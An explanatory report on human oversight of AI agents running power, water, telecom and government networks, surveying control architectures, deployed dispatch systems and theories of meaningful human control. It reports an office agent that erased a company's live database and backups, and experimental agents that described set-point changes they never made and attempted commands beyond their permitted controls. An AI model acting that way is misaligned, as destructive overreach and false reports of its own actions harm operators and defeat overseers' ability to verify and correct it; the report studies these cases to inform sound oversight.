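# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents on critical national infrastructure

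## What does it mean for an AI agent to operate infrastructure?

Critical national infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country. This report covers power, water, telecommunications and government networks. For decades, machines have done much of the moment-to-moment work on these systems, while people in control rooms watched over them. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools or control systems. Utilities, regulators and researchers must now decide how much of the control-room work agents may take over and how much human oversight to keep, meaning what the people responsible for the service should still approve, watch or decide in advance.

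American official documents from late 2026 may refer to artificial intelligence as "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to make this change in wording.

### From the pump to the control room

Most of the equipment on a power or water network is operational technology. NIST, the US standards agency, defines this in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Examples include the computer that runs a pump and the screen on which an operator monitors it remotely.

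Suppose a water company wants to hold the pressure in a main at a certain level, called the set point. A sensor on the pipe measures the pressure and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer at the pumping station. The PLC compares the reading with the set point and calculates from the difference how fast the pump should turn. It sends that value to the pump's motor. The pressure changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. According to NIST, each cycle of such a loop can take from milliseconds to minutes.

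The control room may be many kilometres away. Its supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system polls each station for readings at a fixed interval (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) and receives urgent alarms in between. When an operator sees the pressure drop as the town wakes up, she types in a higher set point. The SCADA server sends it to the PLC, which adjusts the pump to reach that pressure. She does not control the pump directly, and if she leaves her desk, the PLC will keep holding the last pressure she set.

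Operating a pump involves at least two jobs: holding a pressure and choosing which pressure to hold. At a higher level, someone plans what the whole network should deliver that day. An AI system could take over any of this work, and how much that matters depends on which part it takes.

### The Purdue model

Engineers sort these jobs with the Purdue model, which a team under Theodore Williams at Purdue University published in 1992. It arranges the functions of an industrial enterprise in levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the business at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

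| Level | What works there | In the pump example | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Pressure sensor, pump motor | Data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | SCADA and the operator's screen | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
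| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Archive of past readings, maintenance planning | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Budgets, purchasing, long-term planning | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of plant data, including threat detection |

Predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast or classify, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the company has exported from the operational network. This is common practice, but nothing in the technology enforces it. The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology.

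The levels are defined by function, not by where the computers are. In *Excerpt #2* from his book *Industrial Cybersecurity Case Studies and Best Practices*, Steve Mustard makes this point in reply to engineers who think cloud computing has made the model obsolete. A company can move its planning software to a distant data centre without changing what the software is for. Lower levels have shorter planning horizons and must respond faster. Each level must also be able to work without the one above it. The plant has to run without its supervisory system, and if the local controller fails, the equipment must either keep operating safely or shut down. Cloud software may calculate better set points, but Mustard thinks a resilient design keeps the control loop on site.

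The same rule gives a first test for any proposed agent, which is whether the pump keeps running when the agent loses its connection. If the agent chooses set points, the PLC still has a pressure to hold, but if the PLC can do nothing until the agent answers, a broken link stops the pump. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a study of language-model control on laboratory equipment, relied on commercial cloud models, which add unpredictable delay and another way for the network to fail. The study proposes that agents begin as advisers above the existing control systems, flagging abnormal conditions or helping with set-point changes, before anyone gives them authority to close the loop.

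An agent high in the model can still cause harm. A PLC typically controls the equipment at one site, whereas a supervisory system sends set points to many. A mistake in the supervisory system takes effect more slowly but can affect many more sites.

### Fixed automation, learned controllers and language-model agents

A protective relay, which contains no AI, opens a circuit breaker when the current exceeds a value that an engineer has set. NIST notes that such devices carry their own programming and can act without instructions from the control centre, so the person in charge may learn of the action only from an alarm. By choosing the setting, the engineer decided in advance when the relay would act. Anyone with access can read that setting, test the relay with a known current and predict what it will do. The setting may be wrong, or conditions may arise that the engineer never considered,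 but an investigator can still find the rule that produced the action.

A learned controller may take the same readings and produce the same kind of output, such as a pump speed, but it uses a rule that a training procedure fitted to data, not one that a person wrote. CISA and its partners warn that such models can become less accurate when the process drifts away from the training data, and that people may struggle to see why a model produced a particular output. The person in charge can no longer check the controller by reading it, so she has to keep measuring its performance as pumps wear and demand changes. Because the output is still a number on a known scale, her engineers can limit it with a minimum, a maximum and a permitted rate of change.

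A language-model agent's possible actions are much harder to list. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 guide from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and agencies in four other countries, describes such an agent as a language model joined to tools, outside data, memory and a planning process. The person in charge supplies a goal, often an incomplete one, and the agent works out the steps. The same prompt may lead to different actions, and the agent may work faster than people can monitor.

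In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change set points on a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, a test installation built from commercial equipment and run by a PLC. The plant is not critical infrastructure, but the agents did what the operator does in the pump example. In one task the agent had to bring the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber into a given band, and in the other it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. Joo and Kim gave the agent the goal but did not tell it which single set point it was allowed to change, or by how much. A separate safety layer checked every command against a list of permitted set points and against limits on its value, its step size and the total change.

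The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. The safety layer refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen of those named a set point that the agent was not allowed to change in that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Eleven of the fifteen were reasonable ideas, because they concerned the chilled-water set point, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air set point. The agents also had to learn their limits by having commands refused, so a fully briefed agent would probably have a lower refusal rate.

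The agents' false reports are harder to excuse. In at least four runs, agents described set-point changes they had not made. In one of these runs, an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. With GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run lacked support in the evidence available at that point, compared with 4% to 19% with gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn. Fourteen runs on one plant cannot establish a general error rate, but they show that supervisors must decide beforehand which controls an agent can reach, since an agent given a goal in words may use any of them. They also show that supervisors need a record of the agent's actions that comes from the equipment.

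Other researchers have put language models at different points in the control chain. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a heating and ventilation experiment in which a language model replaced the controller. At each time step, the model received the objective, some past examples and the current sensor readings, and answered with a thermostat or fan setting. The paper also describes a design in which a language model sits above a production line, reads a stream of events from several levels of the plant and issues coordinated schedules. In telecommunications and IT networks, an agent usually controls a configuration. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) places the model between evidence, such as logs and alarms, and action, with restricted tools, independent checks, human approval and a way to roll back changes.

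An agent rarely replaces older automation. It may get a demand forecast from a predictive model, send a set point to a programmable logic controller, and depend on a relay to cut the power if a motor overloads. When something goes wrong on such a system, the agent's action may be only one of several causes.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop, in command

Oversight arrangements differ in the role people have in an agent's actions. With a human in the loop, an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system works within limits that people set beforehand, and no person approves or watches each action. With a human in command, people have authority over the whole arrangement and decide the goals, the limits and when a decision must come back to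 them. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission published in 2019 from its expert group, names all of these approaches except human out of the loop.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match all four to work on infrastructure.

| Mode | The person's part | Tasks that Sharma and Pursiainen assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | None in routine operation | Balancing load on a grid within milliseconds; stopping an electrical failure from spreading |
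| On the loop | Supervises, can override or take back control | Predictive maintenance; steady running |
| In the loop | Approves before the action happens | Restoring service; reconfiguring a network |
| In command | Sets goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | Crises, disaster recovery, large-scale failures or cyberattacks |

Sharma and Pursiainen assign the human's role mainly by how fast the system must act and how much harm a mistake could cause. They accept a human out of the loop where people are physically too slow to act, provided that the design itself assures safety, and they require prior approval where a mistake could cause major physical, social or environmental harm. The scheme is a reasoned proposal drawn from earlier literature and standards, not backed by a trial. It also doesn't settle what to do when an action is both too fast for a person and too dangerous to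 leave to a machine. The fourth row, a human in command, differs somewhat from the others because somebody has to set the limits even for a system that runs unwatched, so the role is needed in routine operation as well as in a crisis.

Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as ideal types that a plant may combine or switch between. The water company could use all four on the same morning. A relay protects the pump motor with no one in the loop. An agent makes small changes to the pressure set points while the operator watches and can take over. When the agent proposes opening a valve between two supply zones, the valve stays shut until she agrees. Her managers have already decided which customers should keep their water in a shortage. The question of whether a human is in the loop therefore only makes sense for a particular action.

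### Why infrastructure differs from office software

Software agents became common in offices first, and they can do serious damage there. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses. During routine work, the agent found mismatched login credentials and responded by erasing the company's live database and its backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

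A backup of the data that the agent could not access would have limited that loss. Physical processes have no equivalent of a backup. If an agent orders the wrong chemical dose at a water treatment works, correcting the set point does not help people who have already drunk the water. NIST therefore ranks human safety first in operational technology and protection of the process second, whereas in ordinary IT the confidentiality and integrity of data come first.

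Infrastructure services must keep running. Restarting a machine is a normal response to trouble in an office, but many industrial processes cannot simply be stopped and restarted, and operators may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Much of the equipment stays in use for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for typical IT, so a new agent will often have to work with old controllers that were not designed for it. If the agent is stopped, the process continues. Water keeps flowing, for example, and a person or a simpler controller has to take over managing it.

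Infrastructure networks also depend on one another. NIST describes how a failure could spread from a lost microwave link on a power transmission network. Without the link, the control centre can no longer monitor or command part of the system. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance causes blackouts over a wide area. Water treatment, sewage collection, refineries and pipelines that rely on the grid may then fail too. Sharma and Pursiainen identify electricity and communications as the networks through which failures most often escalate. An operator who approves an agent's action on one network may be unable to see the others that depend on it.

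These differences matter more in some sectors than in others. Government networks mostly handle records and payments, so an agent there is more like an office agent than a pump controller. In telecommunications, engineers can often reverse a faulty configuration, but they cannot recover emergency calls that failed in the meantime.

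## What are AI systems allowed to do on these networks today?

AI systems on infrastructure have very different amounts of authority. Many only advise: they forecast, calculate or draft a plan, and a person does the rest. Others prepare an action that goes ahead once a person approves it, and some switch equipment by themselves. It also matters whether an operator relies on the system in regular service or is still testing it.

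Nobody has a complete list of these systems. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes "limited visibility" of where and how British operators use AI, and evidence that is scattered across sectors. RAND Europe and the UK's AI Security Institute are developing a way to track how much operators depend on AI, what could make that dependence fragile and how well they could recover from a failure. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, an audit in New York found a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI.

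Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, they argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it from the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing them to cyber threats that utilities still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course, so they want safeguards now, before changes become too expensive. AI in turn depends on infrastructure for power, water and telecommunications.

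### Power: forecasts and engineering studies

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that carries about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools that it uses. One predicts how much charge remains in the grid's batteries, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their use. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day or a week ahead in hourly steps. Staff consult the forecasts on an internal website to find and analyse problems in the electricity market.

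ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in the data behind its market prices, because its existing rule-based checks had missed some errors for more than six months. It was then considering language models only as a future possibility, and thought they might one day recommend emergency actions such as load shedding (cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running). It said adoption was slow partly because AI outputs are hard to interpret and explain.

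Engineers at RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid, have connected language-model agents to simulation software. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes the system, which gives the agents 34 tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Some of these tools can make changes, but only to a computer model of the network.

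A typical request is an N-1 analysis, which tests whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any single component. A planning agent breaks the request into steps and shows the plan to the engineer. Once she accepts it, one or more other agents load the network, run the simulations and summarise the results. The system is designed to involve her again at each new round of work. It can also export the study as an ordinary program, so someone else can check and repeat it.

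In early tests, an agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis on standard test networks and on models as large as RTE's real grid. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often the agents succeed. Because a language model can handle only a limited amount of text, the software shortens the simulation results by removing limit violations it classifies as unimportant before the agent sees them. The engineer can still ask for the details, but she has to know that something was left out.

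Duke Energy, a large American utility, routinely uses AI agents in the studies that engineers must complete before a new power station can connect to the grid. These studies check whether the lines can carry the station's output. More than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect in the United States at the end of 2025, and projects that started operating that year had spent a median of over five years in the process. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies the agents, which prepare the data and run the utility's existing simulation software. Duke's engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. AWS, which sells the service, says the agents have cut some data preparation from about two weeks to hours.

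The evidence so far on one Chinese planning agent is mainly about its speed. China Southern Power Grid (2026) announced that its MegaWatt Yunrui agent wrote a planning report for a distribution network in 10 minutes during a conference demonstration. That speed does not show whether an engineer would build the network the report recommends.

Several American projects are at an earlier stage. The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up science with AI. In one funding round, the Department of Energy (DOE) selected 278 projects across many fields of research. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the programme's grid work covers operations, faster connection studies and real-time support for operators. In a later round, Brookhaven Lab was chosen to lead a three-year, $14.2 million project to build a model that simulates the effects of connecting new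 loads to the grid. The model is meant to run a billion scenarios in 24 hours. It would help planners but would not control any equipment.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working on AI tools for the control room. According to the science news site AZoM, PNNL and Amazon Web Services will test AI in the laboratory's grid operating centre on problems such as deciding where to cut power during a wildfire. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of how electricity behaves, partly to reduce the false statements that language models produce. PNNL wants the tools to sort information for an operator, who makes the decision. The partners have announced the tests but no results.

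### Power: AI in Chinese dispatch centres

Dispatchers decide how electricity should flow through a network and order the switching that makes it happen. Several Chinese grid companies now use AI for this work on live networks. Almost all the published results come from the companies themselves in newspaper interviews or press releases.

In Hangzhou, an AI agent called Guangqing suggests plans to the power grid's dispatchers, who issue the orders themselves on the basis of those plans. 张, 张 and 张 (2026) describe its use during a heatwave in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, a report for *Zhejiang Daily*. Demand was rising in one district, and a 220-kilovolt substation was at risk of overload. The shift leader typed in the problem, and the agent produced a map of the load and a plan for supplying part of the area by another route. The shift leader said this saves at least half an hour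 compared with working out a plan by hand.

Guangqing has data on the connections and locations of 505 substations and 9,517 lines. It does one small job unprompted, which is to trace the likely cause of brief voltage dips and text the local maintenance staff. The utility credits the agent with making dispatch more than three times as efficient and raising supply capacity by 18.2%. The report does not explain how the utility measured either figure or how much of the gain came from other changes made that summer.

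The agent in Xiong'an, a new city in Hebei province, has been on trial since February 2026. In the *Hebei Daily* report *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*, 李 (2026) describes a system that forecasts the state of the grid up to 48 hours ahead and marks risks on a map. When several lines fail together, it generates several plans for restoring supply and scores them on criteria such as the number of switches involved and the load on the remaining lines. A dispatcher said it can deliver a plan within a minute, whereas people might need several hours or more to deal with such a failure. The reporter watched it do this for a simulated fault.

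Every instruction in Xiong'an must pass a safety check and receive a person's confirmation, and the system keeps a full record. This puts a human in the loop, although the report does not say whether the dispatcher or the agent sends the confirmed command. The utility describes the safety rules as hard constraints on the agent's planning, but does not say whether software outside the agent enforces them, as the separate safety layer did in Joo and Kim's experiment. By late July, the utility had counted more than 20 abnormal events handled and 22 weak points found in the grid. It did not report how many plans dispatchers rejected, which would show how often their review changed the outcome.

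Shenzhen's dispatch model, Lingxi, has been in regular service for a year. 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026) reports that the dispatch centre for the city's distribution network receives 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day. Lingxi filters them before they reach the dispatcher and suggests responses to the risky ones. A dispatcher now has to watch fewer than 50 signals a day, down from an average of 750.

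The utility says that this makes dispatchers less likely to miss an alarm, which is plausible because nobody reads 750 messages a day with equal care. But filtering also determines which alarms dispatchers see, and they can't respond to one that the model has wrongly removed. The article does not report how often this happens.

Lingxi also reviews operation tickets, the written instructions for switching equipment in a safe order. A dispatcher used to take about 30 minutes to review each ticket, while the model takes ten-odd seconds. The utility says the model is truly replacing work in live operations, but the article does not say whether a dispatcher still has to sign the ticket. If not, the model has taken over a safety check that a person used to make. That would be an early example of the trend that worries Pendleton and colleagues, in which people lose chances to intervene even though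 no one has put an AI system in charge of the grid.

The model's forecasts can also prompt other companies to act. Shenzhen has a virtual power plant, a scheme that coordinates many chargers, air conditioners and batteries as if they were one power station. When Lingxi forecasts an overload, the system immediately notifies the companies in the scheme of the type and amount of help the grid needs. Each company then decides how to adjust its own equipment.

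Other published figures show less about what agents are allowed to do. ECNS's *China Energy deploys 100+ AI agents across industrial chain, boosting productivity* (2026) reports that the state-owned group China Energy has launched 41 agents in power generation alone, and that daily manual tasks at one large coal-fired plant have fallen by 91.8%. The company does not say which tasks were eliminated or whether any agent may change how a generator runs.

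Chinese industry sources expect people to keep making the important decisions for some time. *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026), an article in the business newspaper 经济参考报, sums up their view as AI assisting and people deciding. It covers a newly launched model for the hydro, wind and solar plants along the Yalong River. The model forecasts river flow up to 60 days ahead and helps choose which generating units to run. The climate scientist Deliang Chen told the newspaper that such a system must explain its reasons and the risks, because power dispatch affects public safety.

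Researchers at South China University of Technology propose giving AI agents more authority over grid dispatch in stages, according to *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper (朱, 2026). Specialised agents would first do jobs such as forecasting and analysing accidents. Agents would then spread to the separate desks for load, generation, security and the market. In the last stage, a hierarchy of agents would coordinate dispatch from end to end, still under human supervision. The researchers want agents to work reliably in lower-risk settings before each increase in authority. The dispatch systems in Hangzhou and Xiong'an are closest to the first stage of this proposal.

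### Power: switching without approval

Power companies let automated systems switch some equipment without human approval. A common example is the response to a fault on a feeder, a line that carries electricity from a substation to customers. A circuit breaker trips, and the whole feeder may lose power. The system locates the damaged section, opens the switches around it, and closes a tie switch to connect the undamaged sections to a neighbouring line. Most customers get their power back before a repair crew arrives.

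*开关拒动仍能自动隔离 浙江配网“自愈”能力再升级* (朱 and 钱, 2026), a release from the provincial utility in Zhejiang, China, describes a fault on a 10-kilovolt line in Shaoxing on 6 September 2026. One of the switches this process needed to isolate the fault failed to open. Older automation would have stopped there and waited for people to go to the site. The new system isolated the fault by widening the isolated area to the next switch. The utility calls this the new function's first success on a real fault.

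The system can also try other tie switches in a set order if the first will not close, and it coordinates its response when several switches trip at once. It does all this without a person approving each step. In Shaoxing, it isolated a larger area, which can leave more customers without power until the repair. Engineers accepted that tradeoff when they wrote the strategy. The release calls the system intelligent but names no AI model, so it is better evidence of what utilities will let automation do than of what they will let AI do.

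Dubai's utility is installing a similar system that automatically isolates a failed feeder and moves the remaining customers to adjacent lines, according to the Emirates' state news agency (阿通社, *迪拜水电局采用先进智能系统提升配电网络可靠性*, 2026). Sensors and controllers in the substations along the feeder report to the control centre. Again, the utility mentions "smart analysis" but no AI model, and it has not published restoration times.

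Shenzhen comes closest to combining automatic switching with a language model. Lingxi became part of the city's "self-healing" process in 2026, and automatic restorations on 10-kilovolt equipment now take 1.5 minutes on average, counting only those that succeed. The utility describes this as an improvement of more than 95% over manual work. It does not explain whether Lingxi chooses the switching steps, checks them or only supplies information to older automation, roles that would give Lingxi very different amounts of authority.

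RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators in several countries have started using AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, but it does not name the systems. It also describes AI that acts alone on the customers' side of the meter, either adjusting the heating and cooling of commercial buildings or moving electricity use to cheaper hours. In RAND's simulations of a very cold week in Europe, adjusting the buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%, while moving demand had little effect on prices but reduced sharp swings. Separate RAND simulations found that overall grid performance declined as more operators adopted AI.

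### SAFERai.power and its planned autonomy levels

American utilities do not yet share a scale for describing how much an AI system is allowed to do. In August, EPRI, a non-profit research organisation for the power industry, announced SAFERai.power, an initiative to help create one (EPRI, 2026). It has more than 25 founding members, including Duke Energy, Microsoft, several grid operators and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

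The members plan to produce a risk framework, templates for the evidence that suppliers and utilities should keep about a system, and an open-source tool for assessing each proposed use. The framework will include failure scenarios, guardrails, tiers of use and autonomy levels. EPRI's announcement does not define the levels or specify which would require a person's approval.

A useful scale would have to rate each task separately, because a single system such as Lingxi may both filter alarms and take part in automatic restoration.

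### Water

Like power companies, water companies can use AI for tasks such as forecasting demand, monitoring equipment and planning maintenance. RAND Europe is gathering detailed evidence on the water sector, but its project description does not name any system in which AI controls equipment.

Water treatment works are an obvious place to use AI. Operators add a coagulant to raw water to make fine particles stick together and settle out. The right dose depends on the water's cloudiness, temperature and chemistry. Operators traditionally find it by testing several doses in jars of water, but a storm upstream can change the water before they finish. A learned model can recalculate the dose from each new set of sensor readings.

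K-water, South Korea's state-owned water company, uses AI in this way at its Hwaseong treatment plant, where it also helps run the pumps. K-water itself reports savings in chemicals, electricity and labour, but these do not show how safely the system behaves when a sensor fails or the raw water is unlike anything in its training data. For example, a dose that is slightly too low may save money on most days but be wrong after a flood.

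Oversight depends on whether the software recommends a dose or sends it directly to the dosing pump. An operator who must approve a recommendation can check it against the condition of the water. If the software controls the pump, safety depends on dose limits and independent measurements of the treated water.

### Telecommunications

Telecoms companies already have an autonomy scale of the kind that EPRI's members are planning. TM Forum, an industry association of network operators and their suppliers, divides network autonomy into six levels.

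| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People do everything, with monitoring tools to help them |
| 1 | Assisted | The system carries out repetitive steps that people have configured |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | The system runs some parts of the network by itself under certain conditions |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The system detects changes as they happen and adjusts itself within particular areas of the network |
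| 4 | High autonomy | The system predicts problems, then analyses, decides and acts across several areas; people set goals and deal with exceptions |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The system manages every service and area of the network throughout its life |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for oversight, because at level 4 the system makes the decisions and people mainly set its goals. China Mobile, among others, aimed to reach level 4 by 2025. Claims to have reached it usually apply to particular tasks rather than the entire network.

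Saving energy at night is a typical task. The system monitors traffic at each mobile site, predicts when demand will fall, turns off some of the radio equipment and turns it on again when demand returns. Nobody approves each change, and an engineer would gain little from doing so, since there may be thousands every night and each is easy to reverse. Engineers make their decisions earlier, for example when they set the minimum coverage that must remain so that people can make emergency calls.

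Repairing faults involves more varied actions. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud presented RAN Guardian, an agent that looks for unusual behaviour in the mobile radio network. The companies say it can diagnose problems and carry out corrections. This account comes from the product's supplier and its customer, and it is too general to establish which corrections would need an engineer's approval.

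Independent testing lags behind such announcements. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on agents in communication networks, power systems and two other fields. It found that the benchmarks researchers use do not match the requirements of real operations. It also found that all four fields lacked adequate human oversight of agents and standard ways to evaluate whether an agent is trustworthy.

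### Government networks

Government offices can use agents for administrative work such as answering enquiries, sorting applications and moving information between databases. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious target, a plan to bring agents into half of its public sector. That target does not measure how much authority the agents have. It could count both an agent that drafts a letter for an official to sign and one that stops someone's benefit payment, where a mistake could leave a family without money.

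Software can act more freely in cyber defence, because an attacker who enters one computer may soon reach others. Microsoft's Defender, which is sold to governments and companies, has a function called automatic attack disruption that combines signals from computers, email and user accounts to recognise an attack in progress. When its confidence is high enough, it can cut a computer off from the rest of the network or disable an account without waiting for an analyst, who can reverse the action later.

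Restoring a wrongly isolated machine or account does not always undo the harm. A wrongly disabled account is a nuisance in most offices, but disabling an emergency dispatcher's account could delay an ambulance. The people in charge therefore have to decide beforehand which machines and accounts the software may isolate on its own. To judge the result, they would need to know how many isolations were correct, how many legitimate users were locked out, and for how long.

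### The systems compared

The table covers the main systems for which the human role is at least partly public. "Not stated" means the published account of the system does not give that information.

| System | Stage | Authority | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT forecasts | Regular service in 2025 | Predicts battery charge and large customers' demand | Staff interpret the forecasts |
| RTE study agents | Trial | Run simulations and change a model of the grid | Engineer validates the plan and the results |
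| Duke Energy planning agents | In use | Prepare data and run parts of connection studies | Engineers direct the studies and make final decisions |
| PNNL and AWS tools | Planned tests | Sort information and support decisions | Operator decides |
| Guangqing, Hangzhou | In use | Drafts dispatch plans; texts maintenance staff by itself | Dispatchers issue the orders |
| Xiong'an dispatch agent | Trial since February 2026 | Prepares plans and instructions | Person confirms each instruction |
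| Lingxi, Shenzhen: alarms | Regular service | Removes alarms before dispatchers see them | Dispatchers watch those that remain |
| Lingxi, Shenzhen: operation tickets | Regular service | Reviews switching instructions | Final approval not stated |
| Lingxi, Shenzhen: restoration | Regular service since 2026 | Takes part in automatic restoration; exact role not stated | Not stated |
| Zhejiang fault isolation (no AI model named) | In service; first success on a real fault in September 2026 | Opens and closes switches alone | Engineers set the strategy beforehand |
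| Dubai restoration system (no AI model named) | Being installed | Isolates faulty feeders and reroutes supply alone | Control centre receives live data |
| K-water, Hwaseong | In use | Calculates chemical doses and helps run pumps | Depends on whether the software advises or controls directly |
| Telecoms task at TM Forum level 4 | Claimed by some operators | Analyses, decides and acts within the task | People set goals and handle exceptions |
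| Microsoft Defender attack disruption | Commercial service | Isolates computers and disables accounts alone | Analysts review and can reverse the action |

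## What makes human control meaningful?

Philosophers, lawyers and engineers use the term "meaningful human control" for the kind of control worth having. People have it when they can affect what a system does, understand enough to do so well, and can fairly be held responsible for the result. Confirming each action does not necessarily give people more control than configuring the system in advance. In Xiong'an, a dispatcher must confirm every instruction that the dispatch agent prepares, but may do so without reading it. An engineer may have spent weeks choosing the setting of a protective relay that opens a breaker without anyone's confirmation.

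### From weapons to water

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about British weapons. In 2011, Britain's defence ministry wrote that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be a small technical step and could be legal, but in 2013 the government promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm from weapons, replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the promise was too vague unless the government defined control. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements. The operator must have enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a deliberate action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for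 the outcome. Article 36 added that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, and that this alone is "clearly not sufficient".

In a later paper for a United Nations meeting, Article 36 (2016) based the phrase "meaningful human control" on two premises. The first is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. Article 36 left "meaningful" undefined so that governments would have to negotiate what it required.

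The same paper argues that people lose control as a weapon operates over a larger area or for a longer time, because they can predict less of what it will encounter. This applies equally to infrastructure. Engineers can foresee conditions far better when they let an agent run one pumping station until the end of a shift than when they let it run a whole region's pumps all winter.

Other parts of the idea are harder to transfer to infrastructure. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks", and urged them to specify what humans should control. Infrastructure has no obvious equivalent of an attack. A dosing controller may adjust its pump all day, and nobody could judge each adjustment separately.

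The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) still calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons because the user of such a weapon cannot know in advance exactly whom it will strike, or when. Researchers have also applied the phrase "meaningful human control" to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. Veluwenkamp (2022) explains in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that, in these wider uses, the term should identify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, which are cases where no person is responsible for what a machine did.

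### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the slogan "meaningful human control" into a philosophical theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose fear of open spaces stops him from going out to help an injured person fails the first test, because he recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it. Someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both tests to people and machines working together.

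Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A thermometer tracks temperature because its reading would change if the room got warmer. A good record is therefore not enough, since the system must also respond correctly when conditions change. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs contained snow, and the classifier had learned to look for that, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

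A dosing model could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose storms at one treatment works had always come in cold weather, and the model had learned to raise the coagulant dose when the water was cold instead of when it was cloudy. It would do well until the first summer storm, when it would fail to raise the dose because the cloudy water was warm.

A system can track the reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers rather than those of its operator, so an automated car should obey traffic law even if its driver interprets the rules differently. Engineers can also improve tracking by simplifying the surroundings. For example, a separate lane can keep a car away from cyclists if it cannot deal with them safely.

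The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She may have played her part long before the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving.

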